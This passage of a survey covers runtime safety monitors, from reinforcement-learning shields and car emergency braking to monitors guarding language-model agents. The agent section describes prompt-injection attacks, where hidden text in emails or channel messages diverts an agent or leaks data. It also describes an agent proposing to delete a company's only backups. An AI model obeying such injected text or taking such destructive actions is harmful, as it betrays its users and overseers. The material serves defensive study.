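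The tool can also handle random outcomes, such as slipping on a floor next to lava. It calculates the risk of each action and blocks any whose risk is above a threshold, such as 1 percent or 0.1 percent. But an agent that takes an independent 1 percent risk 100 times has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once.

Other researchers try to learn the shield's model from data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a statistical method that estimates how the machine will respond and how uncertain that estimate is. The shield therefore guarantees safety only with a certain probability, such as 98 percent for balancing a pole on a cart. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, stayed safe and earned the full reward for staying upright, but the shield intervened at every step, so the learning agent never controlled the robot.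 The paper concludes that performance depends critically on the backup controller and on the size of the verified safe set.

A shield can also start with a small safe set and expand it as data accumulate. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), an algorithm proposes a larger safe set, but the old shield stays in use until the new set passes a separate certification step. The method still assumes an initial shield, so engineers need some knowledge of the hazard before the agent takes its first action.

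## Emergency braking and fallback stops in cars

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when the driver is about to hit something and has not reacted. It has reached far more people than Auto GCAS, which flies on several hundred aircraft, or the filters and shields built for robots, most of which have never been used outside the laboratory. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that about 90 percent of new light vehicles made in 2022 had automatic emergency braking.

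In automatic emergency braking, the driver is the primary controller, the software that judges the danger is the monitor, and hard braking is the backup. In a robotaxi, software also does the driving, and the backup stops the car or pulls it over.

### How a car decides to brake

Radar, cameras or other sensors measure the distance to the object ahead and how fast the gap is closing. Distance divided by closing speed gives the time to collision. For a car moving at 20 m/s toward a stationary vehicle 40 m away, the time to collision is two seconds.

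The car first warns the driver. If the driver does nothing, the car brakes by itself, and if the driver brakes too gently, the car brakes harder. To avoid the collision, a car that closes at speed v and decelerates at b has to start braking before the time to collision falls below v/(2b). At 20 m/s and 8 m/s², that is 1.25 s.

Automatic braking is hard to time because drivers can also steer. Moving 2 m sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 s at any speed. At 20 m/s, an alert driver could therefore still swerve about a third of a second after the last moment when braking would prevent a crash. Software that brakes in time will sometimes override a driver who was about to steer around the obstacle. If it waits until swerving is impossible, it can only make the crash less severe. At 10 m/s this conflict disappears, because braking can still prevent a crash with 0.6 s left, when it is too late to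 swerve.

Carmakers have therefore promised less at high speed. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a 2017 Volvo whose emergency braking system could prevent a collision with another vehicle if their speeds differed by at most 31 mph. Above that, the system could only reduce the force of the impact. So emergency braking lacks the usual guarantee of runtime assurance, that the machine never leaves the safe set.

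### Crashes prevented

The best recent estimate of its benefit comes from *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership in which NHTSA and 11 carmakers pool their data. Nine of the carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023, and analysts matched these to police crash reports from 16 states.

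The study compared cars built with and without automatic braking. It had no mileage records for the cars, so it used crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind as a measure of exposure. More driving should lead to more of these crashes, but a car's own emergency braking should not affect them. Suppose other vehicles hit each group of cars from behind 100 times. If the cars without automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 100 times and the cars with it did so 51 times, the estimated reduction would be 49 percent. The study also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

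The table gives the estimated reductions, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Crash type | All crashes | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car runs into the vehicle ahead | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) |
| Car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other non-motorist | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2) | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |

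For pedestrians and cyclists, "all crashes" includes only those with a possible injury or worse, because many of the others are missing from police records. The comparison cars lacked pedestrian braking, though some had ordinary emergency braking.

The intervals for rear-end crashes are narrow because the sample is large, but they do not account for errors in the method. For example, sudden automatic braking could distort the exposure measure by causing other drivers to run into these cars more often. If this happened 5 percent more often, the true reduction would be about 47 percent instead of 49. An error in the other direction is likely, because the records show whether a car had the system but not whether the driver had turned it off.

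Every car with automatic braking also had a collision warning, so the study measured their combined effect. Lane-departure warnings alone had no significant effect on crashes in which a single car left the road, but cars that could also steer themselves back had 5 percent fewer of these crashes. This suggests that intervention may add something to a warning, but the evidence is weak because the confidence intervals overlap.

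Automatic braking improved over time. It reduced rear-end crashes by 45.5 percent in cars from 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6 percent in cars from 2021 to 2023. PARTS suggests that high speeds and impaired drivers may explain why automatic braking had a smaller effect on the most severe crashes.

The estimate for pedestrians is less certain. NHTSA's 2024 rule cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimate of a 25 to 27 percent reduction, about three times the PARTS figure. Darkness probably limits the benefit, since 77 percent of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark.

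### Braking for nothing

Real emergencies are rare, so even a very accurate monitor can produce more false alarms than rescues. Suppose someone drives 400 hours a year and has one real emergency in ten years. Software that assesses the road ten times a second makes about 144 million judgements over those ten years. If one in ten million is wrong and triggers the brakes, the car will brake unnecessarily about 14 times for every real emergency.

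Auto GCAS normally pulls an aircraft up into empty sky, but a car that brakes suddenly may have another vehicle close behind. A driver who has experienced this may turn the system off, as a fighter pilot might.

Land Line's *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles* reports an NHTSA inquiry into about 250,000 Freightliner Cascadia trucks from model years 2017 to 2022. The agency had received 18 complaints of emergency braking with no obstacle on the road. Complaints can justify an investigation, but they can't show how often braking without an obstacle happens, because many drivers never report an incident and some who do may have missed a real hazard.

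### The US rule on emergency braking

NHTSA's 2024 rule would require all new light vehicles to have automatic braking for vehicles and pedestrians from September 2029. The agency estimated this would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. Carmakers had already voluntarily agreed to fit basic systems, but the agreement only covered speeds up to about 25 mph, and most deaths and injuries happen at higher speeds.

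The tests NHTSA proposed in 2023 required a car to avoid the vehicle ahead at up to 50 mph without the driver's help, and at up to 62 mph if the driver also braked. They included pedestrian tests in darkness and two tests for false alarms. NHTSA adopted most of the proposal. Two false-alarm tests can reveal an obvious fault, but they can't establish whether a car brakes needlessly once a year or far less often.

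In November 2024, the regulator amended the rule to clarify the warning signals and correct a pedestrian test, but rejected the other changes petitioners had requested (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked a federal court to review the rule. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) write in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration left carmakers unsure when the rule would apply and in what form.

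On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. The agency says in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It also asks for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. It objected that the government is meanwhile speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The harm from the delay depends on how many carmakers would have met the stricter standard sooner without it.

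### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had equipped with its own driving software. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The table, based on the NTSB's reconstruction, shows how the software's assessment changed.

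| Time before impact | Speed | Software's assessment | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 s | 45 mph | Unknown object, stationary | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | None |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | Bicycle, not in the car's path | None |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
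| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Bicycle, in the car's path | Begins a one-second wait |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept treating a woman steadily crossing the road as an object with no history of movement. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators had encountered people doing so and the test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

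Uber had programmed the one-second wait because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The wait applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than the software allowed. During that second, the software could check the hazard again and the operator could take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the wait began.

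If the danger remained after that second, the software braked hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

### What the wait cost

Removing the wait alone might not have saved the woman. The speeds in the table put the car about 22 m from the point of impact when the wait began. Police found in tests that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or 9 m/s². At that rate it needed about 21 m to stop, so it could have barely avoided her if the brakes had taken full effect immediately. With a delay of 0.2 s, it would have reached the point of impact at about 14 mph instead of 39 mph.

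The software also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s² each second. With that limit, the car would still have been travelling at more than 30 mph at impact even without the wait. Uber's efforts to avoid harsh, unneeded braking had weakened the backup, which started late, increased braking slowly, and did not brake hard to lessen a crash it could not prevent.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have worked, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The reasons were possible radar interference and conflicting brake commands, not false alarms. Both systems used radar on the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing one system's command if both sent one.

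Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before the impact. In 17 variations the car avoided her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors. However, a British research centre repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy, and the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

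With Volvo's system off and Uber's limited, the car depended on its operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including its failure to address people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. Waiting for the operator to act is therefore riskiest when the system rarely fails.

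After the crash, Uber removed the wait, allowed braking to increase four times as fast, and let the car brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision. It also changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority, so Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing its cars at no more than 25 mph, down from 45, and lower speeds make false alarms easier to avoid.

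### A formula for a safe distance

A car that keeps enough distance should seldom need emergency braking. In 2017 Mobileye, an Israeli company that develops driver-assistance systems, proposed formal rules for this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua presented them in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe distance is:

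d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the following car and w is the speed of the car in front. The following car takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are moving at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, a is 3 m/s², b is 6 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The following car travels 10.4 m before it brakes and another 38.5 m while braking. The car in front needs 25 m to stop, so the safe distance is about 24 m, or 1.2 seconds of driving.

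The proof resembles the usual argument for runtime assurance. A car that starts at a safe distance and brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too small can't run into the car in front, as long as both cars stay within the assumed limits. Other rules cover sideways distance, right of way and places where the view is blocked. The rules aim to ensure that a car never causes a crash, but they don't guarantee that it will never be in one.

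The result depends heavily on the assumed limits. The safe distance rises to 43 m if the following car can guarantee only 4 m/s² of braking, and falls to 14 m if it can guarantee 8 m/s². The formula also assumes that the car in front brakes to a stop. If that car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the following car needs 49 m instead of 24 m.

The 2017 paper supports its rules with a proof rather than a comparison of crash rates with and without them. It argues that proving safety by driving alone would take billions of miles. Alan and colleagues tested a similar kind of distance rule on a real truck, which broke the rule until they allowed for its slow brakes. The PARTS data come from ordinary traffic but concern systems that act much later, so they don't show whether Mobileye's distances are right.

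### A pull-over with a pedestrian under the car

When a robotaxi cannot continue safely, it usually stops where it is or pulls over. Stopping in place keeps the car from hitting anything else but may block traffic. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to move again, possibly just after a collision or a fault.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her too, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

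Cruise and General Motors commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent did the technical analysis. In a report published in January 2024, the two firms found that the software had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact. The car therefore started to pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

Staying at the first stop would have been a better fallback than pulling over. The pull-over manoeuvre may have worked as designed, but it was triggered because the car's software assessed the collision incorrectly. A safe fallback therefore depends on the true-state condition, which is especially hard to meet just after a crash, when a person may be too close for the sensors to detect properly.

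Quinn Emanuel also found that Cruise had not clearly told regulators about the dragging. Employees had relied on a video to show it, but connection problems interfered with the playback. California suspended the company's driverless permits about three weeks after the crash, and Cruise recalled its cars to change how they responded to collisions.

### Waymo's stalled cars and its freeway suspension

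A stop that is safe for one car can cause trouble when many cars stop at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and robotaxis operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stalled in the streets. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests that some cars had to wait for an answer.

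If ten requests arrive each minute and each takes 30 seconds to answer, five people can just keep up. If a power cut raises the number to 100 a minute, 50 people are needed. Tests of individual cars would not reveal this shortage, because it arises only when one event makes many cars need help at once.

Freeways pose a different problem because a stationary car in fast traffic is a hazard. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Several had driven into a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that Waymo had also issued two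 safety recalls by the end of the month, one of which did not yet have a fix.

The freeway incidents had more to do with the safety rule than with the brakes. A monitor that checks only for collisions would not have intervened, because a car can keep a safe distance from everything around it and still be somewhere it should not be.

### What 82 percent fewer injury crashes measures

Waymo's overall record is much better than these incidents suggest. Fortune also reports that the company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. A difference this large is hard to dismiss, even if the comparison somewhat favors Waymo.

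Waymo's crash figure does not show how much of the benefit comes from runtime assurance. Waymo also changed the driver and the sensors, added remote support, and chose where and when to operate, and any of these could reduce crashes. A very good primary controller with no safety layer could produce the same figure as a mediocre controller with an excellent one. The PARTS study comes closer to isolating the effect of a safety layer, because people drove both groups of cars and the main difference of interest was the braking system.

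To measure the effect of the layer itself, Waymo would need to publish how often the layer overrode the primary controller and what would probably have happened otherwise. Engineers could estimate what would have happened by replaying recorded trips in simulation with the layer switched off. Volvo did the reverse when it simulated the Tempe crash with its braking system added. Such estimates depend on how realistically the simulation models other road users.

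The total of injury crashes also leaves out failures that hurt no one, such as a car stalling and blocking a street or entering a closed road. Deaths are so rare that only a very large difference in the death rate would show up. Americans have about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles, so even average human driving would lead to only three or four deaths in 270 million miles.

### Commands that are safe now but end the trip

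A car can avoid collisions and still fail to complete its trip. The monitor in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) checks for both problems. Each trip has a destination, checkpoints to visit, areas to avoid and limited fuel. Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts the next few steps and rejects the command if the car would come too close to a collision, miss a checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or no longer have enough fuel. A backup controller then slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

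They tested this in a simple motorway simulator by deliberately introducing faults into the planner's commands. Each method drove 108 trips.

| Method | Trips completed | Trips that entered a forbidden area |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 31% |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety only | 44% | 31% |
| Monitor for driving safety and the trip | 73% | 15% |

The Simplex monitor detected none of the faults that made trips impossible, which was almost certain from the start because it had no information about checkpoints, forbidden areas or fuel. The improvement from 44 to 73 percent is more informative because it shows that detecting the faults often left enough time to respond. In a smaller test of 36 runs with a learned controller, the new monitor also raised the share of completed trips, from 28 to 75 percent.

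When the monitor looked one step ahead, the car completed 52 percent of trips and used the backup almost 17 times per trip. With four steps, it completed 72 percent and used the backup about five times per trip. Looking more than four steps ahead barely increased the number of completed trips.

The monitor also wrongly rejected some commands in trips without faults: 1 percent with a horizon of one step, 8 percent with four, 11 percent with six and 2 percent with eight. These rates do not rise or fall steadily with the horizon, which suggests that they came from too few trips to be reliable. Tsai and Hariri nevertheless chose four steps as the best compromise.

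In all 30 failed trips that Tsai and Hariri examined, the backup took over but could not prevent the failure. Detection was late or missing in only nine of them. In 24 of the 30, the car also broke a driving-safety limit, so the backup failed at its more basic task of keeping the car safe. Slowing down in the same lane cannot take a car back to a missed checkpoint, and in dense traffic it may not even keep the car safe. Tsai and Hariri propose giving the backup better ways to recover, including planning a new route. That would make it more useful, but also more complicated and harder to verify.

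## Runtime enforcement around language-model agents

Monitors in cars, drones and aircraft check commands to brakes, motors and control surfaces. An AI agent's commands go to software, such as a shell that runs programs, a web browser, a payment service or the settings of a company's cloud computers. These commands can also do permanent harm, for example by deleting a database's only backups.

In an agent, a program sends a language model the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with an answer or a tool call, which is text that names a tool and the values to give it. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. It repeats these steps until the model gives a final answer. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that the surrounding program, not the model,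 controls whether a requested call runs. Developers can therefore treat the model as the primary controller and put a monitor between it and its tools.

The monitor can check each call just before the program runs it. Developers can also restrict the agent's whole environment, for example by cutting off its internet access. Or they can track where each piece of data came from and limit what the agent may do with it.

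A boundary is simple, but it cannot distinguish good uses of a channel it leaves open from bad ones. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent allowed to send email. An attacker's hidden instruction could make the agent send sensitive data in a message that looks ordinary.

### Written rules checked before each action

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules about an agent's actions. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions and a response. The response can be to stop, ask the user, run a predefined action or make the model reconsider.

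Suppose a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, meaning the user's son, but the address book also contains a new colleague called Bob. The rule has three parts:

- Trigger: the agent is about to make a transfer.
- Condition: the recipient is not a verified family member.
- Response: ask the user.

Suppose a user has a son and a colleague who are both named Bob, and the agent proposes sending $100 to one of them. Before the payment tool runs, AgentSpec calls a short function that checks whether the recipient is a verified family member. A payment to the son goes through, but a payment to the colleague waits until the user confirms or cancels it.

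In the main test, Wang and colleagues gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and AgentSpec's rules flagged 333, or 79 percent. The paper reports that AgentSpec stops more than 90 percent of unsafe code. The counts support this figure if one excludes two categories in which the agent's code lacked the flaw the instructions asked for. In another category, flaws that leak information through side effects such as timing, the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs.

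Wang and colleagues then inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless. About one alarm in six was therefore unneeded, even though every instruction in the test was meant to be risky.

A second test used an agent that directs a robot in household tasks. The agent carried out none of the dangerous instructions when the rules were in place, compared with up to 79 percent without them, depending on the type of hazard. The share of safe tasks it completed fell slightly, from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. In a third test, on driving software, the rules prevented the failure in all eight scenarios, most of which involved breaking a traffic law.

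These are good results for known hazards. The developers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so the results are little evidence of how well the rules would handle hazards nobody had thought of.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write rules after seeing a tenth of the cases. Its rules stopped 87 percent of the risky code in the remaining cases. Some were too narrow, such as one protecting configuration files that covered only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as a rule against spilling liquids that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

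Checking the conditions took about 3 milliseconds for the programming agent, whose tasks averaged 25 seconds, and 1 millisecond for the robot agent, whose tasks averaged 10 seconds. The delay is much longer when the response is to ask a person or consult a model.

### Separating instructions from data

A rule about individual calls may not catch a normal-looking call that an attacker chose. Language models receive instructions and data as the same kind of text, so an agent that reads an email may obey a sentence an attacker put in it, which is called prompt injection. Costa and colleagues built FIDES, a system that stops such attacks by tracking where data came from, without trying to recognise malicious text.

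FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and labels anything derived from untrusted data as untrusted too. A second label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Bea and Carl may read one document, and Bea, Carl and Dev may read another, only Bea and Carl may read a summary of both. Before a tool call with real consequences, FIDES checks that untrusted data did not influence the decision to make the call.

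This would block most useful work if the model read untrusted text directly, because everything it did afterwards would be untrusted. FIDES therefore keeps the text out of the model's sight. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise the latest three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The agent makes three calls:

1. `read_emails(number=3)`. FIDES stores the emails in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, `#read_emails_0`.
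2. `query_llm("Summarize", #read_emails_0)`. A second, quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails. FIDES stores its summary as `#query_llm_0`.
3. `send_message(to=colleague, message=#query_llm_0)`. FIDES inserts the summary and sends the message.

The planning model never reads the emails, so an instruction hidden in one cannot change the recipient or trigger another call. The instruction can still corrupt the summary, for example by making the quarantined model return an empty one.

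For some tasks, the planning model needs information from the emails, such as whether one of them contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. An attacker may be able to change that answer, but a yes or no is too short to carry a new instruction.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, also uses a planning model and a quarantined model, but the planning model writes the whole plan in advance as a short program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the plan reads a channel's messages, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob a note about a meeting. The plan is correct, but anyone who can post in the channel could plant a false address. CaMeL records that the address came from the channel, so a policy can block the note.

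The policy would also refuse if the address were genuine, because the label records where the address came from, not whether it is correct. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of such designs, reports that strict label tracking often marks too much data as untrusted.

### What the separation costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and 36 attacker goals. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted text reduced the number to 21, and adding the label checks reduced it to zero.

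The zero attack rate is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could come from a field labelled as trusted. Outside a benchmark, someone has to decide which sources to trust without knowing where the attacks will come from. An ordinary agent with the same label checks also allowed no attacks, so the designs differed mainly in how many tasks they completed. The table shows the results without attacks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

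| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered some of the tasks that the checks had blocked, but in banking and messaging it still completed only about half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Other tasks failed because the model confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. A better model, o1, raised the travel score from 41 to 68 percent, though both models are old by the standards of 2026.

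CaMeL also blocks legitimate work. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it without attacks on the same 97 tasks, using a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It completed 49 tasks and blocked 26, all of them unneeded interventions. The other 22 failed because the plan did not do what the user wanted.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons are unfair to the protected agents. In practice, an agent without label checks often has to ask a person before every action with consequences. Under that rule, an ordinary agent using o3-mini completed 24 percent of AgentDojo's tasks without asking anyone, and FIDES completed 50 percent. PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES that gives the planning model information about the labels and policies, completed 59 percent.

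PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to approve data instead of actions. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of ten separate calls. With another model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19 versus 37 over the benchmark) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73 versus 76 percent). Approving data carries a risk, because an instruction that the user overlooks in an approved email then counts as trusted.

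In 84 tests of a web-browsing agent, attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model and the website. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks. The tasks suited PRUDENTIA because the agent only had to post a comment or vote for a post, which it could do without reading untrusted text.

Kolluri and colleagues measured the delay in steps instead of seconds. PRUDENTIA took about as many steps per browser task as the ordinary agent, roughly six on one website and eight on the other. They also note that the guarantee covers only attacks, so a model that misunderstands a trusted request can still do harm with trusted data.

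### Proofs about data and plans

Label tracking can miss information revealed by a step that a program skips, as Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show for CaMeL in *The LLMbda Calculus*. Suppose a program changes a public variable only if a secret account balance is low. If the variable stays the same, the balance must be high, but CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when the program changes it. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s. Costa and colleagues do not claim that FIDES prevents such indirect leaks. They prove only that secret data do not flow directly to places where outsiders can see them.

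Garby and colleagues designed a programming language for agents in which every operation passes on the labels. They proved that secret data cannot change the probability of any public result, except by affecting whether the program finishes. A similar result holds for untrusted data, unless the program explicitly declares some of it trusted. A computer checked the proofs, which cover every agent written in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. The proofs also cover the program that calls the model, so there is no separate, unverified version of it.

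An agent written in this language resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks in AgentDojo's banking tasks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score. As the two successful attacks show, a proof about data flow does not rule out harm, because harm also depends on which flows the policy allows.

CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues built on CaMeL, checks the whole plan before the agent runs any of it. It turns the plan into a model with finitely many states and checks this model against rules in temporal logic, the kind of language used to specify shields. One rule for an agent that handles security alerts reads:

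AG (create ticket ⇒ AF (resolve incident ∨ escalate to the response team))

AG means "always, on every path", AF means "eventually, on every path", and ∨ means "or". The rule therefore requires the agent to resolve or hand off every incident for which it opens a ticket. A shield cannot enforce a rule that something must eventually happen, but CaMeLoT can check it because the complete plan already exists.

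If the plan breaks a rule, the checker returns a sequence of steps that leads to the violation, and the planning model uses it to repair the plan. Checking the plan before the agent acts also saves work. If a rule requires approval before the agent disconnects a computer, CaMeL would detect the missing approval only when the agent reached that step, possibly after a long investigation.

In a test, CaMeLoT rejected all seven unsafe plans, whereas a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL cannot express, so this result was largely predetermined. CaMeLoT could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 benchmark policies. It does not replace CaMeL's runtime checks, because some facts, such as who can read a shared file, are unknown until the agent acts.

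### A second model as judge

Some harmful commands come from a trusted request and break no written rule. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that has to free disk space on a database system. It finds a backup folder named "active", takes the name to mean that backups are being made there, and proposes to delete the contents. The folder holds the only copies from which the company could restore its database, but the command is valid and the agent has permission to run it.

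He and Yu's system is an admission gate, which checks changes to cloud computers before they take effect. The agent cannot run the deletion itself. It submits a description of the change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and a record of its observations and reasons for acting. The gate sends these to several language models that can read data but not change anything. Each has a role, such as security auditor or database administrator, and returns a signed vote. The model acting as database administrator could find that the folder contains the live restore points and veto the deletion. The gate carries out the change only if it receives enough valid votes, and riskier changes need stronger agreement.

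He and Yu tested the system on 500 scenarios modelled on real cloud operations. A single judge approved 18.5 percent of the unsafe changes, and the group approved 0.3 percent. The median delay was between 1.5 and 4.1 seconds, depending on the risk. That is about a thousand times longer than AgentSpec's checks take, but a delay of a few seconds hardly matters when changing a firewall or a backup.

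The improvement depends on the judges making different mistakes. If three judges each approved 18.5 percent of unsafe changes independently, all three would approve only 0.6 percent of them. If they all made the same mistakes, the figure would remain 18.5 percent. He and Yu require judges from different model families because models with similar training tend to fail on the same cases.

The safety results leave out ambiguous scenarios, where a judge would be most useful because written rules can often handle the clear ones. The main results also cover unsafe approvals and delay but not the share of safe changes that the group refused, which matters because a judge could avoid every unsafe approval by refusing everything.

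### Which systems inherit a guarantee

He and Yu state that they do not aim to prove that an approved change is safe. Their gate can guarantee only that the required judges voted for the change. The system uses the layout of runtime assurance, but its monitor can be wrong about safety.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a design that keeps more of the original argument. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each amount is within the budget, but together they exceed it by $5,000. Neither agent can detect this because each has access only to its own part of the records. In this design, agents can only propose changes, and a central program checks each proposal against rules about the complete records. It accepts the $45,000, refuses the $60,000 and logs both decisions.

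Sterling proves that every accepted change preserves the rules, even if an agent's proposal results from an error or an attack. This is the inductive argument for runtime assurance. The backup is refusal, which is safe because it leaves the records in a state that already satisfies the rules. The proof does not cover a rule that doesn't express what people wanted, and a human supervisor can still approve a change that breaks a rule.

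The rules come from an ontology, a structured description of the things, processes and roles in a field. Sterling has written ontologies for medical billing and for the disclosure of security flaws. A human expert writes the ontology, but a language model turns it into roles, rules and code, so someone has to check the translation.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar separation to advice for industrial plants. It tests whether a recommended action is acceptable, not just whether the model diagnosed the fault correctly. For example, a model may recognise that a chemical reactor is losing cooling but recommend an action based on a faulty flow sensor. Each recommendation must pass five checks, covering the completeness of the record, the evidence, the hazard, the permission to act and the simulated physical consequences. A recommendation that fails any of them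 receives no score. Waiting, checking a reading or calling a human can be the right answer.

ADMITBench covers two plants, a reactor and a distillation column. It works offline, so it cannot stop a command in a running plant. Misra and colleagues cite Simplex as a precedent but state that the benchmark "does not inherit the formal safety guarantees" of runtime assurance.

| System | What its developers prove | What it inherits |
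|---|---|---|
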